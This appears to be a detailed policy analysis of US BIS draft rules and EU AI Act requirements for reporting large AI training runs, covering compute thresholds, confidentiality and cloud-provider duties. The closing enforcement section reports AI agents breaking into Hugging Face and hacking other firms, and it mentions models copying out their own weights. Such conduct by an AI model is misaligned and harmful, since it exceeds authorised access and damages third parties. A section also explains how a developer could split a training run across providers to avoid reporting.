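Aggregation protects companies less well than usual in such a small industry. BIS releases data from its space survey only in aggregate. If two AI companies reported clusters above the threshold and BIS published their combined capacity, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. With 15 companies, a total would reveal less, though one very large company could still account for most of it.

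### Who else should read the reports

MIRI agreed that much of the information was extremely sensitive, but warned that this should not become an excuse for "insufficient reporting or oversight". It suggested sorting the information by how much harm a leak would do:

- The highest tier would hold algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished insights that let AI systems learn much faster or acquire dangerous skills. MIRI compared these to weapons designs. It would also put the locations of model weights and the details of cybersecurity here.
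- The middle tier would hold information for particular agencies or trusted partners, such as the results and methods of evaluations. MIRI thought the government's AI Safety Institute should probably see tests of dangerous capabilities even if the public did not.
- The lower tier would hold general information that could do little harm if it got out.

Tiers make strict protection practical, because BIS would not have to protect a company's contact details as strictly as a weapons design. They also keep BIS from treating everything as moderately secret. But one document can belong in two tiers. A report of a dangerous-capability test may also describe the training method that produced the capability, so BIS would have to split it before passing on the results. Assigning the tiers is also difficult, because companies know best what is sensitive but have reasons to mark everything as top secret.

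MIRI's system would have been awkward to combine with the existing regulation, which puts all survey responses in one class. Even a harmless fact from the lower tier could not be published on its own unless the under secretary determined that withholding it was contrary to the national defence.

The act is vaguer about sharing within government. A paragraph that Congress added in 1953 and removed in 1992 barred the disclosure of certain price-control records "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. The remaining text has no such bar on sharing with other agencies, and BIS carries out many of its surveys at the request of the Defense Department and others. BIS could therefore probably have shared AI reports with another agency, but it would have had a weaker legal basis for sharing them with private researchers unless the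 company agreed.

IAPS wanted more sharing than the draft provided for. It asked BIS to develop criteria for which body should receive what, and to tag groups of reports on an issue so that a particular body could see them for a set period. A biosecurity office might, for instance, receive all test results on biological weapons for the next six months without BIS approving each one. IAPS's most ambitious idea was for BIS to act as a clearing house, processing and sorting safety-critical information before passing it on. METR more modestly asked BIS to publish guidelines on how it would share information inside and outside the government.

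Every extra copy creates another place to attack. As an invented example, suppose each office that holds the reports has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year, independently of the others. With one office the risk is 2%. With six it is:

1 − 0.98^6 ≈ 11%

A clearing house could keep the risk closer to the lower figure by sending out conclusions instead of reports. It could tell the biosecurity office that two developers' models had recently begun to help with a certain step in making a weapon, without naming the developers or describing their methods. BIS would need staff who could recognise an important biological result, or specialists from other agencies who came to BIS to read the reports.

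This is also the weak point in the industry's case for narrow collection. If BIS can't interpret a test result and may not show it to anyone who can, data minimisation implies that BIS shouldn't collect it. The government would then have less information because it had refused to share, which is the outcome MIRI feared. It seems better to decide first which experts will read each kind of answer, and then to collect what they need.

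MIRI's warning matters most where the sensitive evidence is also the most informative. This was the case in METR's assessment of the pace of AI research at Anthropic, because the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. If reporting had been compulsory, BIS or the AI Safety Institute could have read that evidence in confidence and told other agencies in general terms what it implied.

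### Rules the government already uses

Since 2002, the United States has had a programme, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, through which the owners of systems such as power grids and water supplies can tell the government about weaknesses in those systems. CISA runs it. The statute expressly exempts what owners submit from FOIA and from state and local disclosure laws. Officials may see this information only if they have training and a need to know, and one who knowingly discloses it without permission can lose their job and face a fine or up to a year in prison.

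The programme would have addressed most of the companies' legal concerns. It also bars regulators from basing enforcement directly on protected submissions, and bars anyone from using them directly in a civil lawsuit if the company submitted them in good faith. OpenAI similarly asked for use to be limited to a single purpose.

But the programme protects only information that companies submit voluntarily. BIS wanted to compel answers, so the reports it received would not have qualified. The restriction on enforcement would also have been a problem for BIS if a report had revealed that a company was breaking the law.

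The chemical-security programme is a closer model, because its reports were compulsory. It had its own category of information, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, which was protected from public disclosure and restricted to readers with training and a need to know. BIS could have written similar handling rules for AI reports under its existing powers, but it could not have given itself a new FOIA exemption. The portal that the intruder reached in January 2024 held the chemical programme's records. They were encrypted and the keys were stored separately, which gave them a protection that the handling rules could not.

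## The proposal that cloud companies report foreign customers' training runs

A developer that rents chips instead of buying them leaves the supplier with records of the contract, payments and hours used. In January 2024, more than seven months before it published the draft rule for developers, the Commerce Department proposed to use those records. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and to report any that trained a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The foreign customers themselves would not have had to report to the bureau.

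The draft covered "infrastructure as a service", the rental of servers on which customers run software of their choice. The identity checks came from an order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It was aimed at foreign hackers who attack from rented American servers and move on before investigators can trace them. Biden's Executive Order 14110 added the reports on AI training. BIS combined both requirements in one draft based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, whereas the developer rule was based on the Defense Production Act.

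### Which models, and what a provider must know

The draft covered models that could aid or automate part of a cyberattack and that either meet the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model or have other "technical parameters of concern". Its examples of such aid include finding software flaws, choosing targets and generating disinformation. The draft did not specify a number of computing operations. The Commerce Secretary would set the technical conditions later, publish them in the Federal Register as "interpretive rules" and update them as the technology changed. BIS said only that the conditions might include an amount of pre-training compute.

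An agency can issue an interpretive rule without public comment because, in theory, the rule only explains a duty that already exists. But BIS called the Secretary's conditions "binding", and they would have determined which contracts a provider had to report. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centres and smaller cloud companies, objected that BIS could not lawfully skip the comment stage for conditions with that effect. BIS was also asking providers to comment on a duty when they could not tell whether it would apply to a few of their customers or to thousands.

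A provider would have had to report a covered transaction once it had "knowledge" of it, a term BIS took from its export rules. Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness if a company ignores facts it has or deliberately avoids learning them. A provider that signed a contract for 50,000 AI chips, for example, could not avoid the duty by deliberately not asking what they were for. The draft didn't expressly tell providers to monitor customers, but it assumed they had tools to detect relevant training runs, since they would have had to describe those tools to BIS in a yearly certification.

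The Bureau of Industry and Security gave worked examples that go beyond ordinary rental. In one, an American company invests in a foreign company and pays partly in cloud credits, with reason to believe the credits will go towards a covered model. In another, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer, and the model does not initially meet the technical conditions. The deal becomes reportable when changes made during training, or new findings about the model's abilities, give the company reason to think the model will meet them.

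The Secretary could exempt a provider with a good programme against abuse from the identity checks and the yearly certification, but not from the AI reports. Oddly, an exempt provider would still have had to name the customer behind a training run without first having to verify who that customer was.

### Deadlines and contents

| Report | Due |
|---|---|
| Provider's first report to BIS | 15 days after the transaction, or after the provider knows of it |
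| Foreign reseller's report to the provider | 15 days, counted the same way |
| Provider's filing of the reseller's report with BIS | 30 days after the transaction |
| Answers to BIS's further questions | 15 days after the request |
| Correction of an error | 15 days after the provider knows of it |

The draft's definition of a transaction includes proposed deals, so BIS would often have heard of a run before it began. If a customer signed on 1 March for a run starting on 1 April, the report would have been due on 16 March. Under the quarterly schedule for developers, a run agreed on 1 March could have gone unreported until 15 April.

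BIS did not say which date counts if a provider learns of the training late. If the 15 days run from the transaction, a company that discovers in May that its customer has been training a model since March is already overdue. It makes more sense to count from the discovery, since the duty to report depends on knowledge, but a provider would have wanted that in writing. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The maximum would have been $140 million for a contract worth $70 million, which is Heim and Koessler's estimate for the chips in a run of 10^26 operations. Wilful violations could have led to prison.

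The first report would have identified the customer by name, address, ultimate owner, means of payment (down to the credit card number), email address, telephone number and the internet addresses used to reach the account. On the run itself, it would have given:

- the estimated number of operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- training practices, including the main type of AI chip;
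- how the customer protects its model weights;
- any security breach or insider incident in the past four years that gave someone unauthorised access to the weights or source code.

BIS estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average. That is plausible for listing the customer's details, which a provider would mostly have on file, but not for listing four years of another company's security incidents.

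### Why CSET wanted the AI reports to wait

Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), supported the identity checks as a first step. Knowing who rents the servers helps to find hackers and people who might train dangerous models. But they advised BIS not to require the AI reports until it had persuaded allied countries to adopt matching rules.

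The main objection to the proposal was that BIS has no authority over foreign cloud companies. If only American providers reported on their customers, foreign developers could switch to other providers, whether because they had something to hide or because they didn't want a foreign government to know about their models. American companies would lose business and BIS would not learn about the training runs. Allied governments might also resent the collection of information about their own developers.

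Feldgoise and Dohmen also found the proposal's purpose unclear. BIS had explained how hackers abuse rented servers, but not why it wanted to monitor the training of models rather than their use. Criminals don't need to train a model, since they can download open ones for free, and Feldgoise and Dohmen cite reports of criminals using Meta's Llama 2. They suggested that BIS might do better to look for dangerous models in use on cloud servers, if that was technically feasible.

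The criticism is fair, but detecting the use of downloaded models looks harder than detecting large training runs. A training run of 10^26 operations occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, whereas someone using a downloaded model may need only one server. To tell that server from millions of others, a provider would have to look at what its customers were running, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

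Feldgoise and Dohmen also said that in any later reporting rule, BIS would have to define more precisely which abilities counted, because any model that writes computer code could arguably aid a cyberattack, and most recent language models write code. They said BIS should also set a compute threshold and revise it regularly. They considered such a threshold imperfect but probably the best option available.

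In their comment, they don't consider that waiting for allies could mean years of negotiations, during which BIS would learn nothing from providers about foreign training on American servers. A narrow American rule might also have given other governments something concrete to copy.

### Customer privacy

BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, argued that the AI reports would force providers to break the Stored Communications Act, which generally forbids them to give customers' records to the government without legal process. The government can get basic details such as names and payment methods with a subpoena, but it needs a court order for other records and a warrant for the content of communications. BIS was asking for nearly the same basic details by regulation, without a subpoena.

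This was probably the best legal objection to the draft, since an agency cannot override a statute by regulation. BIS had said in general terms that it had tried to make the rule consistent with national and international obligations, but it did not explain how the reports would comply with this act. The act allows disclosure with consent, so providers could perhaps have put a consent clause in their contracts. It is unclear whether consent counts when a customer must give it to get the service.

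To avoid the conflict, BSA proposed that foreign customers using more than a set amount of compute, for example 10^26 operations, report to the US government themselves, and that the provider only check that they had done so. This solves much of the privacy problem, and the customer knows the information being reported. But it removes most of the benefit of asking a supplier, because BIS would again be relying on the developer's own figures. The check would still have some effect if providers had to refuse service to customers who hadn't filed, though BSA doesn't say they should.

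The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which promotes privacy and free expression, was concerned that the identity checks would lead providers to build up large stores of personal data, which governments could demand and hackers could steal.

### What a provider can see

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition told BIS that providers cannot monitor the work customers do on their servers, so they cannot know when someone is training a model. Even if they knew, few would have staff able to judge whether the model met the technical conditions. BSA added that contracts often bar providers from looking at customers' data, and that some local laws limit what they can see.

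But a provider has to know how many chips a customer rents and for how long, or it couldn't send a bill. For Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, 10^26 operations take:

10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

Even at full peak speed, those chips would need 28 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations with 16-bit arithmetic. If a customer has rented fewer hours than that, the provider can tell without inspecting the customer's files that the customer did not reach 10^26 operations on those chips. Above that level, the provider would have to ask the customer, because a bill, like a chip registry, doesn't show whether the chips were training a model or running a finished one.

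The industry's objection is valid for some parts of the draft but not others. A provider could have reported the customer's identity, the chips, the dates and an upper limit on the number of operations, but it would have known about break-ins at the customer's offices only if the customer told it. A plain compute threshold and a shorter list of questions would have resolved most of the objection. The coalition itself asked BIS to let providers rely on customers' certifications about their models.

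### Lost foreign business

ITIF, the think tank that includes the Center for Data Innovation, warned in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the draft rule could become "the CLOUD Act of AI reporting". The CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that US companies hold abroad, and France and other European countries have used it to justify rules that disadvantage American cloud companies. ITIF expected the draft rule to provoke the same reaction. Foreign developers regard their use of computing as a trade secret, and could avoid the reporting by choosing a non-American provider. According to Friedman's *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (2024), Amazon Web Services also told the department that the rule might drive customers to foreign clouds or to less secure servers of their own.

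In a joint letter, CCIA (2024) and ten other associations asked BIS to handle the AI reports in a separate rule and to consider limiting them to "countries of concern". Under that limit, cloud companies would not have had to report training runs by a developer in Germany or Japan. The limit would also have made the identity checks more important, since a developer in a listed country could try to rent computing power through a company registered elsewhere.

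Neither BSA nor the joint letter estimated how much business American providers would lose. The identity checks might have put off many customers, because a provider can hardly tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them. The AI reports would have affected very few customers at a threshold of 10^26 operations, because hardly any model had reached it in 2024. But each of those customers would have had a very large account.

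BIS had also excluded providers' foreign subsidiaries from the definition of a US provider. A customer could therefore have signed up with an American company's European subsidiary, apparently without coming under the rule, unless the subsidiary was reselling its parent's servers and so counted as a foreign reseller. The exclusion would have reduced the commercial damage but left a considerable gap in what BIS could see.

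### Finding a run that nobody declared

A cloud provider's report is useful because it doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. Suppose a foreign developer tells its own government about a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations, while an American provider reports that the same company has booked enough chips for 1.5 × 10^26. If the two governments share these reports, they can ask the developer about the difference. If the developer has declared nothing, the provider's report is the first sign that the run exists.

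BIS's two proposals would not have produced such comparisons by themselves. The developer rule applied to US persons and the cloud rule to customers who were not US persons, and the two rules defined the term almost identically. For most runs, BIS would therefore have received one report or the other, but not both. The cloud rule would not have covered an American developer that hid a run on rented chips. BIS could have checked American developers in this way only by extending the cloud providers' duty to domestic customers. To check foreign developers, it would have needed the kind of arrangement BSA suggested, in which developers report to their home governments and those governments share the information.

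A cloud provider isn't entirely neutral. It may not want to lose a $70 million customer, and in BIS's example of cloud credits, it is also an investor in the developer. A developer that owns its chips has no cloud provider to report it, so the chip registry proposed later that year would have been a better check.

### Splitting a run between providers

Feldgoise and Dohmen pointed out that a developer could spread its training over several providers so that each one's share stays below the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 could be split into three contracts of 4 × 10^25 each.

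Running all three parts at once is difficult because different providers' chips are not joined by the fast links found within a single cluster. Researchers are developing methods in which groups of chips work independently for longer and combine their results only occasionally. But a developer could instead use the providers one after another. It would train at the first until the total reached 4 × 10^25 operations, save a copy of the model, move the files to the second and continue training. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the files would total several terabytes, which a good connection can transfer in hours.

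Under the draft's wording, each of the three contracts was arguably reportable, because each "could result" in the training of a covered model. But each provider would see only a third of the run and have no reason to suspect the rest, so it would not know to report its contract.

BIS could have made it harder to split a training run among providers by setting their reporting threshold well below the one for models and adding up the reports on each customer. If providers had to report at a fifth of the model threshold, a developer would need at least six of them to stay hidden, and BIS thought four large companies dominated the market. The identity checks would have helped show that several accounts belonged to one owner. But BIS would have received many more reports about ordinary customers, most of whom would not be training anything of interest. BIS would still have missed any part of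 the run on a foreign provider's servers. That gap is a better argument than the risk of lost business for CSET's advice to bring in allies first.

### What became of the rule

BIS had not finalized the proposal when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to require AI reports but left Trump's 2021 order on identity checks in place. BIS could therefore have gone ahead with the identity checks alone, much as Feldgoise and Dohmen had recommended.

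BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry on the Federal Register tracking website FR Tracker, still lists the draft as a proposed rule and links it to no final one. This is weak evidence, since the site had not yet processed the document's text. The entry also does not show whether BIS has formally withdrawn the proposal, which the Reginfo.gov entry for RIN 0694-AJ35 should record. Without a final rule, the draft does not require American cloud companies to report anyone's training runs.

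## Notification in the European Union and South Korea

Neither of the Commerce Department's drafts became binding, but the European Union's duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A "provider" is a company that develops a model, or has one developed for it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. South Korea's law took effect in January 2026. Its reporting duty also depends on training compute, but the law requires companies to describe their safety work and does not give the government early warning of training runs.

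### The presumption at 10^25 operations

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission can change that threshold, or supplement it with benchmarks, without new legislation.

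Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the condition is met or after it becomes known that it will be met (European Commission, *Article 52*, official copy of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026).

Read literally, Article 52 requires developers to notify if a model has high-impact capabilities, however much compute it took. A developer that matched the best models with 5 × 10^24 operations would therefore have to notify. The European Commission reads the article more narrowly in its 2025 guidelines. Until it adds other benchmarks, developers have to notify only if they meet the compute thresholds. Small developers therefore don't have to judge whether they have reached the frontier, but the Commission has to find unusually efficient models itself. Fewer models fall into this gap than would have under the BIS draft,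 because the EU threshold is a tenth as high. Sam McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations doesn't show whether any took fewer than 10^25.

### When the two weeks begin

The notification period can start before training does. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of a passage from the act's preamble, explains that training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance, so a provider can know that its model will cross the threshold before training is over. The recital adds that early notice matters most for open models, because it is harder to make a model comply with the act after anyone can download it.

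The guidelines therefore ask providers to estimate training compute before the large pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission.

Suppose a developer signs a contract on 1 March for 20,000 Nvidia H100s, to use for 60 days from 1 April. On 10 March its engineers work out the total, assuming that the chips achieve 40% of their peak:

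20,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 operations

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer signs the contract for the chips |
| 10 March | Its engineers estimate 4.1 × 10^25 operations |
| 24 March | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 1 April | Pre-training starts |
| 15 April | The run passes 10^25 operations |
| 30 May | Pre-training ends |

The Commission learns of the model 67 days before pre-training ends. If the notification period started only when the model crossed the threshold, the deadline would be 29 April, five weeks later.

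The deadline depends on when the developer "knew", which is open to dispute. An official might argue that anyone who signs for that many chips knows on 1 March, which would put the deadline at 15 March. A developer that did not do the calculation until 31 March might claim to have until 14 April. The guidelines make the second reading harder to defend, because the test covers what the provider can "reasonably foresee" and not only what it has written down. Erben and colleagues thought a developer would typically be sure one to three weeks before the run, which would put the deadline between a week before training starts and a week after. That is still much earlier than BIS would have heard of a run decided on just after a quarterly notification.

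If the first estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the model's compute, even after release. For example, a provider might pre-train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and later add 2 × 10^24 of reasoning training. The EU adds the stages together, which BIS's draft did not do, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the provider must notify, even if the model has been on sale for months.

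A developer could argue that the act doesn't require notification before release. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, so during training there would be no such model and no provider. But on that reading the words "it becomes known that it will be met" would have almost no effect, and the recital is plainly meant to cover notices during training. The Commission's reading seems better for a model that the developer intends to sell in Europe, but its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

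The argument is stronger for a model that the developer uses only internally. Under the guidelines, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that used a model only to speed up its own research in California would probably meet neither condition.

### One model, many releases

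The European Commission treats everything a provider builds from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the versions have different names. It does this because developers change their models constantly, and nobody has found a good way to distinguish a small change from a new model.

If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, as Epoch AI believes, the two are a single model under the guidelines, and OpenAI would not have had to submit a new notification despite the large jump in test scores. It would still have had to reassess the model's risks, because that duty lasts for the whole life of the model.

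The same rule affects older models. Providers that had a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A version released today may get that extra time if its pre-training run produced a model that was on the market before the 2025 date. The European Commission acknowledges this in its answers to common questions, and adds that telling a new model from an old one may require technical details that are not public. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether a release should have led to a notification.

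### What counts towards the total

The guidelines' general rule is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, which is why they include post-training and private synthetic data. If a developer merges the weights of several models or starts from existing weights, it must add the compute that went into them. Besides evaluations, the guidelines exclude:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
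- experiments that only taught the staff something, such as research that led to a more efficient training method;
- training the teacher from which a smaller model is distilled;
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning;
- recalculating intermediate results to save memory.

The exclusion for teachers makes a large difference. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^24 operations to train a small model on a trillion tokens written by a 400-billion-parameter teacher. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the data costs:

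2 × (400 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 operations

The developer must count the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The small model's total is therefore 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the threshold, even if training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a great deal of data. They treat this much compute, together with an ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Crossing this threshold doesn't require a notification, but the provider must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Openly licensed models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation requirement. Compute and output type aren't always reliable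 signs, so the Commission also looks at what the model does. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, and neither is a weather model of that size.

### What changed after the consultation

The Commission consulted the public on a draft of the guidelines between 22 April and 22 May 2025. The act itself sets the threshold of 10^25, so respondents could not change it, though they could influence how developers count towards it. The lower indicator was open to change. It was 10^22 operations in the draft, according to the law firm comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and the Commission raised it tenfold in the final version.

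The European Commission explains the change in a footnote. Universities and research nonprofits had trained several of its reference models below 10^23 purely for research, and the Commission decided that these did not represent the models the act was meant to cover. A model with a billion parameters can be trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens with 10^22 operations and about 17 trillion with 10^23, so the old threshold could have covered a fairly modest academic project.

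The final guidelines' rules for counting training compute are closer to the industry's published position than to what some researchers proposed. They follow the Frontier Model Forum on number formats and on operations repeated to save memory, though not on discarded synthetic data. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training, but the Commission could hardly have adopted this because the act's preamble expressly includes fine-tuning and synthetic data. Erben and colleagues wanted estimates from both the hardware and the model's design. The Commission accepts either, so it loses an easy way to check the figure.

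### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is again the indicator, and a modification counts as significant when it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

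Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a third of which is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company that used more than this to train the model further would have to notify the Commission as the provider of a model with systemic risk. Its documentation would have to cover only the modification.

If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The rule is therefore stricter for companies that modify a model whose developer keeps the figure secret. If a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a company that knew this could use up to 10^26 more to modify it before becoming a provider, about thirty times as many as a company that didn't know.

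The Commission admits that few modifications reach the one-third threshold today. It justified the threshold by saying that a change of that size should alter the model noticeably, but much smaller changes can do so too. A company that made a strong reasoning model from another developer's open model, using the roughly 20% estimated for DeepSeek's R1, would stay below the threshold. The Commission could still treat the company as a provider, because the test is a significant change in capabilities and the threshold is only an indicator. But the company would have little reason to report itself, and the original developer cannot be expected to report what another company did with its weights.

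### Arguing that a model carries no systemic risk

Along with its notification, a provider can submit arguments that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and should include benchmark results or, if training isn't finished, forecasts of them. The Commission strongly advises adding details such as the number of parameters, the training data and the techniques used.

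The best argument for a challenge is usually that the model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission treats this as a standard that changes over time and will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations, around an eightieth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, has a decent case that its model is behind the most advanced ones. Successful challenges can therefore have part of the effect of raising the threshold, one model at a time.

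Pointing to safeguards doesn't help a provider's argument, because in the Commission's view a model that would be dangerous without its filters still carries systemic risk, and the filters are part of how the provider manages it. The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even if the provider has filed an argument, and they stop only if the Commission accepts the argument and tells the provider so. If the Commission plans to reject the argument, it must first send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. A provider whose argument is accepted must notify again if the facts change substantially.

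This makes an early challenge rather speculative. In the dated example, the developer would have to predict on 24 March how a model it starts training on 1 April will perform. Hooker's complaint that such predictions have a poor record applies here too. The Commission has reduced the problem by saying it may consider new evidence sent after the notification.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also put a model in the systemic-risk class itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. This is the EU's answer to the capable model that falls below the threshold. Annex XIII of the act lists what the Commission must consider:

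- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences;
- benchmark results, the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
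- the number of registered end-users.

The list is close to the risk index that Hooker wanted. It suits designation better than notification, because many of the figures on it do not yet exist when a provider has to notify. A designated provider's new duties apply from the day the Commission informs it of the designation. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

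The Commission can also designate a model whose provider crossed the 10^25 threshold without notifying the Commission. The provider's duties then apply from the day the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider for failing to notify. The Commission must first find out about the model, however, and although a public benchmark can reveal a surprisingly capable small model, cloud companies are not required to tell the AI Office about a large undeclared training run.

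### What a company sends, and when

The notification contains little more than the compute figure and how the provider arrived at it. Providers make contact through a dedicated email address, according to the European Commission's summary page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which also mentions practical guidance for notifying.

The detail comes later, mostly through the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it meets the act's duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, X has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

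The safety chapter adds several documents, each with its own date:

| Document | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|
| Framework: how the company assesses risks and decides whether they are acceptable | Within five business days of the company confirming it, which must happen within four weeks of the notification |
| Model Report: the risk assessment, test results and safeguards for one model | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report |
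| Updates to either | Within five business days of the company confirming them |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Serious cybersecurity breaches include the theft of model weights and a model copying its own weights out.

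In the dated example, a signatory that notified on 24 March would have to confirm its framework by 21 April, while the model was in its third week of training. If it released the model on 1 July, the Model Report would be due the same day. The AI Office would have known about the model for three months but might not see the test results until the public got access. This is the arrangement's main flaw for an authority that wants time to run its own tests before release. The Commission partly compensates for this by encouraging informal contact during training, and it can send a formal request for information at any time.

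Companies that don't sign the code still have the same legal duties. They must explain how they meet those duties, for example by comparing their own measures with the code's, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information. This extra paperwork is probably a stronger reason to sign than agreement with the code.

### Confidentiality under Article 78

Article 78 of the act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the act to keep what they learn confidential. The interests it protects include trade secrets, source code, and public and national security. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

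The article settles in statute several points that BIS had left open, including data minimisation and the deletion of old reports. Unlike the BIS draft, it covers a first notification as clearly as later answers. It does not define adequate cybersecurity, so companies have to rely on the AI Office's own assurance that its protections are adequate.

As with FOIA in the United States, public requests for documents could expose what companies submit to the European Commission. Under a 2001 regulation, EU citizens and residents can request documents from the Commission. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A requester could argue that there is such an interest in a report on a model's dangerous abilities, but the Commission could also rely on a separate exception for public security,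 which has no public interest override.

Article 78 also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has a confidentiality agreement with them, and BSA's proposal for cloud customers would have needed that kind of agreement. A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 gives companies under investigation some further protection. The Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out how the Commission evaluates models, who may see the file in a case that could end in a fine, and how the Commission protects confidential information in that file.

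### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers already training a model above the threshold on 2 August 2025 were to notify the Commission within two weeks of that date. For the first year the Commission could designate models but could not fine providers, so it relied on them to comply. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

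Days before the powers took effect, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI notified the EU of the intrusion under the act, according to Euractiv. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission then asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission did not ask every provider, because it was already in close contact with some of them.

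Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these requests went out on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. The subjects overlap with BIS's planned questions on security and testing, but the AI Office asked when it saw a need rather than on a quarterly schedule. In practice, the AI Office can therefore request reports as needed, a power IAPS wanted BIS to have.

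Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies had received requests and linked the requests to the incidents. This exaggerates the safety inquiry. Euractiv counted more than 30 companies that had received questions about copyright, a separate matter, and the Commission did not name the developers it had asked about security.

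In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, took a harder tone, saying it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control and mentioning the power to recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. This could decide a case, because the act covers a model only once it has been placed on the EU market, and the agents in such incidents may run on unreleased versions. By 17 October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers dispute whether the act covers such cases.

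Staffing may limit the AI Office as much as the law does. In July 2026 the office had 145 people, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to figures a Commission official gave Soares. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had urged early use of the powers, wanted the office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. A short notification suits an office of this size because it identifies those providers and gives staff little to read.

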